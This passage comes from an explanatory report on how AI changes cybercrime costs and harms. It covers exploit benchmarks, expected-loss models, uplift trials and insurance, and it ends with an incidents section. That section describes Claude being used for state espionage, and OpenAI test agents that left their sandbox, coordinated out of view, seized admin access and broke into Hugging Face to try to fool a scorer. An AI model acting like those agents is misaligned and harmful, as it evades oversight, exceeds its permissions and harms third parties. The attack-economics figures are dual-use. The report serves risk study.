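Two contracts accounted for 92% of that money. What an attack earned depended mostly on how much the contract held at the time, and had no clear relation to how complicated the attack was. Skill at extracting the money also mattered. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by finding every pool of money exposed to the same flaw.

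A few large thefts dominate the totals, so growth rates based on them are unreliable. Xiao and colleagues found that the best models' takings had doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year. In the May 2026 update, which used 12 newer attacks, Cheng and colleagues put the doubling time at 0.7 months for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5. At that rate, the takings would grow about 145,000-fold in a year, from $35 million to $5 trillion. Smart contracts hold only tens of billions of dollars, so the trend cannot continue for long.

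### A profit of $109

None of these totals is a profit, because they leave out what a real thief would spend searching for flawed contracts. The researchers already knew that every contract had a flaw. To include the cost of searching, Xiao and colleagues had agents scan 2,849 recently created contracts with no known vulnerabilities, each with at least $1,000 available for trading. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total.

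Scanning all the contracts once with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 each. On average, the two exploits brought in $1,847 each and cost $1,738 to find, leaving a profit of $109 per exploit. One was worth about $2,500 and the other about $1,200, so missing either would have meant a loss. These figures leave out the thief's time and the cost of hiding the money.

A tenfold fall in the cost of scanning would make a large difference to such a thin margin.

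| | As measured | If scanning cost a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the whole scan | $3,476 | $348 |
| Net profit per exploit | $109 | $1,673 |
| Share of contracts that must have a usable flaw to break even | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 15,000 |

Profit per exploit would rise about fifteenfold. The change in the last row matters more, because it would make searching worthwhile even where flaws are ten times rarer. In the actual scan, one contract in 1,425 had a flaw the agent could exploit, and that rate was barely enough to cover the cost of the scan.

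Such a fall is plausible. Across four generations of Claude models, released within about six months, the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70%. If that continued, the cost of those tokens would fall tenfold in just under a year, even if the price per token stayed the same. A thief could also save money by skipping contracts that are unlikely to have a flaw.

Competition would then reduce the profit, since only the first thief gets the money. Four days after the agents found the smaller flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. The larger flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when the contract held more. Owners can search too, and they only have to check their own contract. That costs $1.22 a scan, far less than the $1,738 an attacker spends to find a contract worth robbing.

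### Newer measurements

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, tested newer models on 200 past attacks and recorded the cost of each attempt.

| Model | Cost per case | Total simulated theft | Average share of the real attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.39 | $57.4 million | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $4.45 | $45.5 million | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.37 | $44.7 million | 37% |
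| GPT-5.4 | $3.27 | $25.3 million | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.92 | $10.7 million | 20% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, took 78% as much as GPT-5.5 at 15% of the cost. GPT-5.4 did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on the average case but took less than half the money, another sign that the totals depend heavily on a few rich targets. Across the full collection of attacks, the median theft was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million.

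GPT-5.5's 200 attempts cost $478 in total, which would be a very small outlay for a return of $57.4 million. But Huang and colleagues told the agents which function had the flaw and what type of flaw it was, which a real attacker would have to work out. Such help can matter a great deal. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) point out in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that guidance from people raised one agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7% on EVMbench, a test that OpenAI released with two cryptocurrency firms in February 2026.

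Their own results are the strongest evidence against reading these tests as good news for attackers. They collected 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026, too recent for any of the models to have seen, and had five agents try to repeat each one without hints. All 110 attempts failed. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws when that was its only task, so the difficulty was largely in turning a flaw into a profitable transaction.

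This is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of 20 contracts that attackers had exploited after its training data ended. The set-ups may explain part of the difference. SCONE-bench gave agents eight tries, the contract's code and balances, a tool for finding the best trades and a starting balance of a million units of cryptocurrency. Peng and colleagues' agents had to look up the state of the blockchain and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. The models they tested also all came out before Mythos Preview, which succeeded on all 12 of the newer SCONE-bench attacks. A thief with a good harness probably gets results closer to SCONE-bench's, but someone who simply asks a model to rob a contract may get nothing.

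Repairing a contract is harder than attacking it on these tests. GPT-5.5's fixes stopped the original attack in 48% of the cases that Huang and colleagues used for patching, but only 23% also left legitimate transactions working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 99% of the attacks but kept legitimate transactions working in only 1% of cases. Most of the contracts in the collection can't be changed once they are on the blockchain.

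### Exploit brokers and bug bounties

Outside smart contracts, the closest thing to a public price for exploits is what brokers pay for them before reselling them, often to governments. Pesoli and colleagues cite the 2024 price list of one broker, Crowdfense, which offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day. It offered up to $5 million for exploits in Android, $3.5 million for the Safari browser and $3 million for Chrome.

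Differences in what the exploits can do help explain the gap between these prices and a $2,000 Linux exploit. The Linux exploit used a flaw that already had a fix, and it worked only for someone with an account on the machine. Brokers pay for exclusive, working access to up-to-date devices, which usually requires chaining several exploits. According to Mozilla, even a high-severity Firefox bug is rarely enough on its own to take over the browser.

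Brokers also pay for reliability, because an attacker may get only one attempt before the target notices. AI may also be starting to make exploits more reliable. Cheng and colleagues report that, for one Chrome flaw, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the public exploits worked only some of the time.

A software company pays a bug bounty to someone who reports a flaw to it. The company wants enough evidence to fix the flaw, while a broker's customer wants it to stay secret and unfixed, because a fixed flaw loses most of its value to an attacker. Google paid out more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, enough to buy about three iPhone exploits at Crowdfense's prices. That total was a record and over 40% more than in 2024.

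AI has begun to change bug bounties. In April 2026 Google revised its rewards for Android and Chrome to favour the kinds of report it considered most useful for security. Pesoli and colleagues expect other companies to follow, paying less for reports of unconfirmed flaws, which a model can produce cheaply, and more for reports that include a reliable demonstration and a tested fix.

The most recent broker price list that Pesoli and colleagues cite is from 2024, so it can't show how the newest models have affected prices. Pesoli and colleagues expect complete exploit chains to remain a separate and expensive product. AI pushes broker prices in both directions, so economic reasoning doesn't settle whether they will rise or fall. Prices should fall as more people become able to write exploits. They should rise as software has fewer flaws left to find, as happened when phone makers improved their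 security before 2024. A rise in broker prices would therefore be good news for most users, though it might look like a sign of growing danger.

### Cheaper ways in

Making software bugs cheaper to find lowers the cost of an attack only if exploiting a bug becomes the cheapest way in. Suppose a thief can trick a clinic's receptionist into giving up a password with a campaign that costs $100 and works one time in ten, so each success costs $1,000 on average. If AI cuts the cost of breaking in through an unknown flaw from $20,000 to $2,000, the thief will still go after the password. The cost of an attack won't change until breaking in through a flaw costs less than $1,000.

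The available figures partly support this objection. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches, in which attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of cases, by abusing login details in 22% and by phishing (tricking people with fake messages) in 16%. The security company Mandiant, which investigates a different set of incidents, found exploits in 33%, stolen login details in 16% and phishing in 14%. Many exploits in such cases use flaws that are already public.

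Smart contracts show the same pattern, even though anyone can search their code for flaws. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) examined 218 cryptocurrency thefts that totaled about $7.76 billion. Stolen private keys, which work like passwords, caused 24.4% of the losses. Phishing caused another 19.5%, nearly all of it in a single theft. SCONE-bench left out both kinds of attack because its agents couldn't carry them out.

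But exploiting known flaws is one of the cheap routes, and AI makes it cheaper. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Writing the exploit used to take days or weeks, which gave users time to install the fix. The two Linux examples suggest that a model can now write one in a day for less than $2,000.

How much this speed is worth depends on how attackers use flaws today. Pesoli and colleagues cite data from the security company VulnCheck on vulnerabilities first seen in attacks in 2025. Attackers had exploited 29% of these on or before the day they were published. Faster work after publication makes no difference to those, but it could matter for the other 71%. It may matter even more for the flaws that nobody attacks, since only about 1% of the vulnerabilities published in 2025 had confirmed attacks by the end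 of the year. Many of the rest are probably useless to an attacker, but some may not have been worth an expert's time.

Zhuo and colleagues make a similar argument about software that attackers have neglected. An exploit costs the same to write whether ten organisations use the program or ten million, so attackers have concentrated on popular programs. If a thief earns an average of $50 from each organisation that uses a program, a $20,000 exploit breaks even at 400 organisations and a $1,000 exploit at 20. Cheaper exploits would therefore expose programs that were safe because they had too few users to be worth attacking. Agents might also earn more than $50 per victim by searching each victim's files for whatever is most valuable, which used to be too expensive.

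## How expected harm is estimated

To estimate how much more victims will lose, a developer needs to know more than what an attack costs the thief. It also has to estimate how many people will attack, how often they will succeed and how much damage each success will do. Nobody can observe most of these quantities directly, so developers estimate them from expert judgement and a few trials with human participants, then multiply the estimates together.

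### Capability, uplift and marginal risk

Capability is what a model and its harness can do in a test. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach that is due to AI, and measuring it requires comparing similar people attempting the same task with and without AI. Safety researchers mostly use the word for dangerous gains, but it also covers useful ones, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds, and it can differ from both capability and uplift.

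Suppose a new model can break into the dental clinics' booking system nine times out of ten. An expert thief who already succeeds that often gets no uplift in success rate, though the model may save time, while a novice who could never do it without a model gets a large uplift. But if the novice could already download an open-weight model that works just as well, releasing the new model adds almost nothing to the clinics' expected losses, so its marginal risk is close to zero.

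Marginal risk depends on the baseline a developer compares the release with, and developers use different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that a shifting baseline can hide a growing danger. If ten releases in a row each raise losses by 5% from the level just before, each increase looks minor, but losses end up 63% higher than they were before the first release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most current evaluations don't systematically compare open-weight models with the tools people already have.

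*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer could do the subtraction. It first estimates how long an attack takes without the model and how many would-be attackers would spend that long on it. It then repeats the estimate for the model with its safeguards. Suppose that an attack takes 100 hours without the model, and five would-be thieves in a thousand would put in that much work. The bare model cuts the time to 20 hours, which 50 of them would spend. Safeguards raise it to 60 hours, which 12 would spend. The release then adds seven attackers per thousand, while a bare release would have added 45. (These figures are invented.)

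### Four factors multiplied together

Most estimates of expected harm use some version of this formula:

yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

In the following invented example, AI raises each factor by a fifth.

| | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 10 | 5% | $200,000 | $10 million |
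| After | 120 | 12 | 6% | $240,000 | $20.7 million |

The loss more than doubles, although none of the four changes would look alarming on its own. Errors multiply in the same way, so if each of the four numbers could be off by a factor of two, the estimate could be 16 times too high or too low.

The chance of success is usually a product too, because an attack has several steps. Suppose a thief can get into a clinic's system by tricking the receptionist, which works 20% of the time, or by exploiting a flaw, which works 10% of the time. If the thief tries both and they are independent, at least one works 28% of the time. The thief must then take over an administrator's account (60%), copy the records unnoticed (50%) and get the clinic to pay (60%). Multiplying the four probabilities gives about a 5% chance of completing the attack. If AI triples the success rate of exploiting the flaw to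 30%, the chance of getting in rises to 44% and the chance of completing the attack to 7.9%, which raises the expected loss by 57%.

### The SaferAI study

The most detailed public attempt to fill in these numbers for AI is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 study led by the research organisation SaferAI (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It sets out nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. They range from hobbyists sending phishing emails to state hackers spying on governments. Those in between include sabotage of infrastructure and ransomware, where criminals lock a company's files or threaten to publish them unless it pays.

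For each scenario, the researchers first used incident data and past cases to estimate the yearly loss if AI gave attackers no real help. They split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 goals that attackers pursue, such as getting in, gaining higher permissions and stealing data. An attack succeeded only if every step did, so they estimated the chance of each step given that the previous one had succeeded, and multiplied these chances to get the chance of the whole attack.

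They then linked each factor to a benchmark, either Cybench or BountyBench, which contains 40 real vulnerabilities from bug bounty programmes. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to suppose that a model could solve a given task and every easier one. The experts then estimated how many attackers there would be, or how likely a given step would be to succeed.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of five benchmark tasks for each of ten factors. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They discussed their disagreements in an online workshop and then revised their answers. Repeating this for the other eight scenarios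 would have taken too much expert time, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

Murray and colleagues combined the estimates using Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. It does this many times. The average of the results is the expected loss, and their spread shows how uncertain the experts were.

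The researchers ran the calculation for the best benchmark scores of the time, 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Expected losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest rise was in phishing, where models could already write personalised emails and gather information about targets. Expected losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The experts' estimates also had narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the highest losses and lowered the average, so the two falls may be weak evidence about real attackers.

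No single factor explained the uplift across scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor, and the simulated experts mentioned that the risk of arrest and the shortage of infrastructure limit how often attackers try. A developer that tests only whether its model makes attacks succeed more often would miss the model's effect on how many people attack and how much damage they do.

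Human experts expected far more uplift than the simulated ones. On the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the gap in total uplift could exceed a factor of ten. If the same bias affected the other eight scenarios, their results are too low. The human answers also had problems. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

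At higher capability levels, the human experts' estimates also had fatter tails, meaning that extreme losses became more likely relative to moderate ones. The average loss was higher than at least three quarters of the results. A few very pessimistic estimates therefore accounted for much of the expected loss, and replacing one or two of the nine experts could have changed it a lot.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that attackers could get around every safeguard and that defenders would not respond with new measures, and both assumptions raise the estimates. The models they considered date from 2025, and newer ones have far surpassed them. Expected losses were much higher for a hypothetical model they included that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks. Mythos Preview achieved a perfect score on Cybench in April 2026, so Cybench scores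 can no longer be used to distinguish that hypothetical model from Mythos Preview or the stronger models that followed.

### Trials with human participants

Controlled trials could replace some of this guesswork. The RAND research institute ran one for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and asked everyone to complete three attacks from start to finish. Most differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills.

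AI helped novices most on the first few questions. Aguirre and colleagues think it mainly gave them either the basic skills or the motivation to keep going, rather than helping with every task. Safeguards slowed people down. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those people needed three or more further requests to get past it.

These results were out of date almost immediately. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. The human participants in the earlier study had chatbots and up to eight hours. The follow-up had no control group, but this matters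 little for the hardest challenges, which people without AI had almost never solved.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in a November 2026 trial of people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers matched 40 testers into 20 pairs by experience and randomly chose one from each pair to use Claude Code with a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network, which had some systems facing the internet and others behind them. Testers earned one to eight points for each proven weakness, depending on its severity. The researchers also let the agent attack the network once by itself.

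| | 20 testers without AI | 20 testers with AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached internal systems | 3 | 13 | No |
| Went outside the permitted targets | 2 | 15 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI scored higher, but the highest score overall, 158, came from a tester without AI. The agent alone scored higher than the average tester with AI but never reached the internal systems, so the testers seem to have contributed something the agent lacked. With only 20 people in each group, the true rate of reaching internal systems could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38% without AI and from 41% to 85% with it.

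Testers who reached the internal systems found weaknesses on about eight machines on average, with or without AI. In terms of the formula, AI seems to have raised the chance of a successful break-in more than the damage that followed, although only three people without AI reached those systems. The testers who strayed outside the permitted targets had no criminal intent, and the formula leaves out such cases because it starts from the number of attackers.

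It isn't clear who gains most from AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that Hack The Box, a security training company, compared 120 teams that used AI agents in a competition with 958 that did not. The company found the largest gains among experienced teams and weaker results among less skilled ones, which suggests the opposite of the RAND trial's result. But the comparison was not randomised, so the teams that used AI may also have differed from the others in other ways.

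Trials like these measure the chance of success and sometimes the speed. They can't show how many more people will take up crime, how often they will attack or what their victims will lose. Researchers also can't run a realistic trial with state hackers.

### Estimates of worldwide losses in 2026

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates worldwide losses to provide a baseline for judging AI's effect. GovAI's summary, *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, puts the total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total comprises $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in extra spending on defence. If the central estimate is right, a 2% rise due to AI would add $10 billion a year, but the total is far too uncertain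 for a rise of that size to be noticeable.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this baseline to model a release. It adds up the extra loss from several kinds of attack and multiplies the total by an exposure factor. This factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's service, lower if the developer restricts access, and possibly higher for an open-weight model. For a model like Mythos Preview, the paper calculates that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of its public-access level to keep the added loss below $1 billion a year. This implies an added loss of roughly $67 billion a year under public access.

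That number is much less reliable than it looks because Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative values for the attack volumes, success rates and exposure factors. They also took the $1 billion limit from a California law that applies it to a single incident, while their model adds up the harm from a year of attacks.

The estimate also counts only what attackers gain. In the earlier example, AI raised the yearly loss from $10 million to $20.7 million. If defenders halved the attackers' chance of success by using the same AI to repair their software, the loss would fall to $10.4 million, leaving almost no marginal risk. Defenders' gains can be large. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that companies with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian companies without it, and found no sign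 that attackers exploited the additional flaws.

Catastrophes are harder to estimate than ordinary crime because there are few or no past cases. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* includes a July 2026 report on whether AI could enable a catastrophic attack on the US power grid. Such an attack would have to cut off around 100 million people for about a week, roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Data are poor even for common crimes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete figures for the yearly number of AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies.

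### What insurers charge

Insurance premiums are based on estimates of loss that insurers, unlike experts answering a survey, back with their own money. But a premium also includes the insurer's costs, its profit and a charge for the risk of a very bad year, so it doesn't measure expected loss alone. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 clinics, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $200,000 to a cyberattack. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If the attacks are independent, the total will rarely exceed about $26 million. But if all the clinics use the same booking software and a single flaw exposes them all, the insurer might pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $2 billion in the other. The expected loss is still $20 million a year, but the insurer would need to charge a much higher premium, or might refuse to sell the cover.

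*How Anthropic's Mythos is fueling cyber risk aggregation fears* (Snape) reported that insurers' main worry about Mythos Preview was this second kind of loss. They first responded by changing what policies covered. On 28 April 2026, three weeks after the model's launch, *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* (Garlick, 2026) described insurers adjusting wordings and exclusions rather than prices. *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion article in Insurance Journal, predicted that premiums would rise and exclusions would expand, but its prediction is not evidence that either happened.

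The law firm DAC Beachcroft saw more exclusions for AI-related losses, but also saw insurers explicitly agree to cover them. Another law firm, Fenwick, considered cyber policies the most stable source of cover for such losses. Changes in coverage make premiums harder to interpret. If a clinic pays the same premium as last year for a policy that no longer covers attacks through shared software, its protection has become more expensive.

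Insurers were also reconsidering their loss models. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?* suggested that actuaries revisit their assumptions about how often attacks occur, including attacks on cloud providers that many companies share. *Cyber insurance in the age of Claude Mythos*, by the risk-modelling company CyberCube, reported that in the company's own models the loss ratio (the share of premiums paid out in claims) has a 25% chance of being at least ten percentage points above plan and a 10% chance of being at least 20 points above. An insurer that planned to pay out $60 of every $100 in premiums would have a one in ten chance of paying $80 or more. These figures are settings in a model that CyberCube was reviewing because of Mythos, so they don't measure how much risk Mythos added.

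Alessandro Lezzi, head of cyber risk at the insurer Beazley, thought the cost of running such models was limiting attackers for now, according to Insurance Business' *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?*. The bill of less than $20 in the RAND follow-up suggests that cost is a weak barrier to simple attacks, though a large campaign with the strongest models would cost far more.

There is little public evidence on premiums, especially for the second half of 2026. Most policies run for a year, so many would not yet have come up for renewal when insurers first reacted. Even a clear rise in premiums would be hard to attribute to AI, since they also depend on competition between insurers and on recent claims.

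### How security companies' shares reacted

Share prices react within minutes, but they are a less direct measure of victims' losses. In February 2026, shares in major security companies fell after Anthropic released a Claude feature that finds vulnerabilities in code, because investors feared that AI would replace the companies' products, according to SecurityWeek. On 27 March, after a leak revealed that Anthropic was testing Mythos, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell 5% and Okta and Zscaler fell 6%, according to Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*. Security shares fell again when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April, even though CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were partners, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*.

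Analysts at the investment bank Stephens said that models like Mythos might increase threats rather than reduce the need for security. Ramaswamy considered April a good time to buy shares in the two companies named in *CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks Are Underappreciated AI Cybersecurity Bets*. A later market report, *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector*, credited the model with a rally in security shares, though CrowdStrike's shares then fell 8% and Palo Alto Networks' fell 3% in the week the companies announced their earnings.

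A security company's share price reflects the profits investors expect it to make. More dangerous attacks can raise those profits by increasing demand for protection, while an AI model that does the company's job more cheaply can reduce them. A fall could therefore mean that investors expect less danger, or that they expect just as much danger but think customers will buy protection elsewhere. Fears about AI were also weighing on other software shares in early 2026, so part of each fall may have been unrelated to security.

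## Attacks and accidents seen so far

Insurance premiums and share prices reflect what people expect to happen, and by late 2026 there were real incidents to compare with those expectations. The best documented are a spying campaign run largely through Claude, an attack tool that criminals built with AI, a break-in by OpenAI's models during a test, and a scare over flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites.

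### Espionage through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

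The operators built a harness around Claude Code and gave the model a false account of the work's purpose. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an analysis of access to frontier models, reports that Claude then carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. It scouted networks, found and exploited vulnerabilities, collected passwords, moved from machine to machine and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in only at a few decision points.

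If the operators' time was the limit, doing only 10–20% of the work themselves would let them run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its claims by hand.

Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The published reports describe the targets by industry and do not estimate the losses. Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts and added measures to flag similar attacks, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

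### A zero-day exploit that criminals built with AI

On 11 May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit for a popular open-source system administration tool. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, an extra check after the password, such as a code sent to a phone. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) called this the first confirmed case of its kind.

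The criminals planned to use the exploit against many targets at once, but their mistakes in implementing it probably interfered. Google's researchers discovered the exploit and told the tool's maker, which issued a fix. Google says only that this "may have prevented" the attack, and there is no documented damage. According to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026), Google did not believe the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, and did not identify the model they used.

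The case shows that criminals can get a zero-day exploit with AI's help. It is weaker evidence that AI gave them an ability they lacked, since nobody knows whether the same group could have found the flaw without it. The case also complicates the argument that thieves will keep using stolen passwords as long as those are cheaper than exploits, because thieves can use the two together. A flaw like this one makes stolen passwords useful against organisations that had added a second login check.

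### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have, so that it could measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a separate sandbox without direct internet access, but could fetch software packages from an internal service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents used this service to exchange messages and to reach the internet. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

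OpenAI had several chances to notice, as its OpenAI technical report shows.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left notes for each other and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw an agent do both |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator powers over the package service | On-call staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
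| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, blocked the known routes and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Built a new message board, got back online and found exposed Hugging Face logins | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it |
| 16–17 July | Continued attacking OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face went public; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
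| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it disclosed its role |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face. The three researchers, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer. This corrected the usual explanation, which OpenAI (2026) gave in its first disclosure, that the models were after the test's solutions. The agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task within hours of finding each other, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have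 raised their scores.

Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part. The 898 ExploitGym tasks include 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to end up on the board.

Woodward and Rogoyski object to the claim that the models "went rogue" because they think it shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In their view, the models were following OpenAI's instructions to find complex paths through a computer system. OpenAI was not running its monitors for the models' written reasoning on these tests, and it later found that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

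But the agents' reasoning counts against the idea that they were just following instructions. One agent noted that its instructions covered the assigned target, "not external HF", but went ahead after another agent posted permission. Some agents refused to take part. Of the 533 active on the board once the attack was under way, more than 90% joined it, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's report left out the exact wording of its instructions, which would help settle the matter.

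The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories, along with credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also got into one account on each of four other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained attack code. They switched to an open-weight model, which helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

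Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from the company and read over a thousand unredacted transcripts. However, they had only six days on its premises, looked mainly at 7–13 July, and gave OpenAI the right to remove non-public information. They said no important information was missing as a result, but they did not check OpenAI's own report.

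### Testing for the same behaviour

After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and built a test to see whether its models would do something similar again. It gave them the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment containing decoys, which were off-limits systems that a model might attack instead of solving its task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of trials. Astra, the more capable model that OpenAI was about to release, never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

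A simulated test like this can reveal a tendency without endangering anyone and compare two models under the same conditions. The difference between 56% and zero is too large to be luck unless there were very few trials. But the test doesn't measure how often either model would do this in ordinary use. OpenAI found separately that running a model with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could make it over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A hundredfold reduction would bring 56% down to about half a percent.

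Even if Astra had made no attempts in 1,000 trials, its true rate of attempts could be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, about 30 of every 10,000 agents would go after off-limits systems, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. In July, one agent's discovery of working logins started an attack that hundreds of others joined. A test that runs each agent alone would miss this kind of group behavior.

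A model might also behave well because it has learned to avoid this particular kind of cheating, or because it recognises a decoy. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect security restrictions and had drawn on the incident to prepare it for release. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model from Astra's family used material that earlier agents had left to regain administrator access to the package service. That model had different late-stage training, so Astra's good result may depend on its own training and may not carry over to later versions.

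### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws spread before the fixes were released, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than defenders. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install the fixes.

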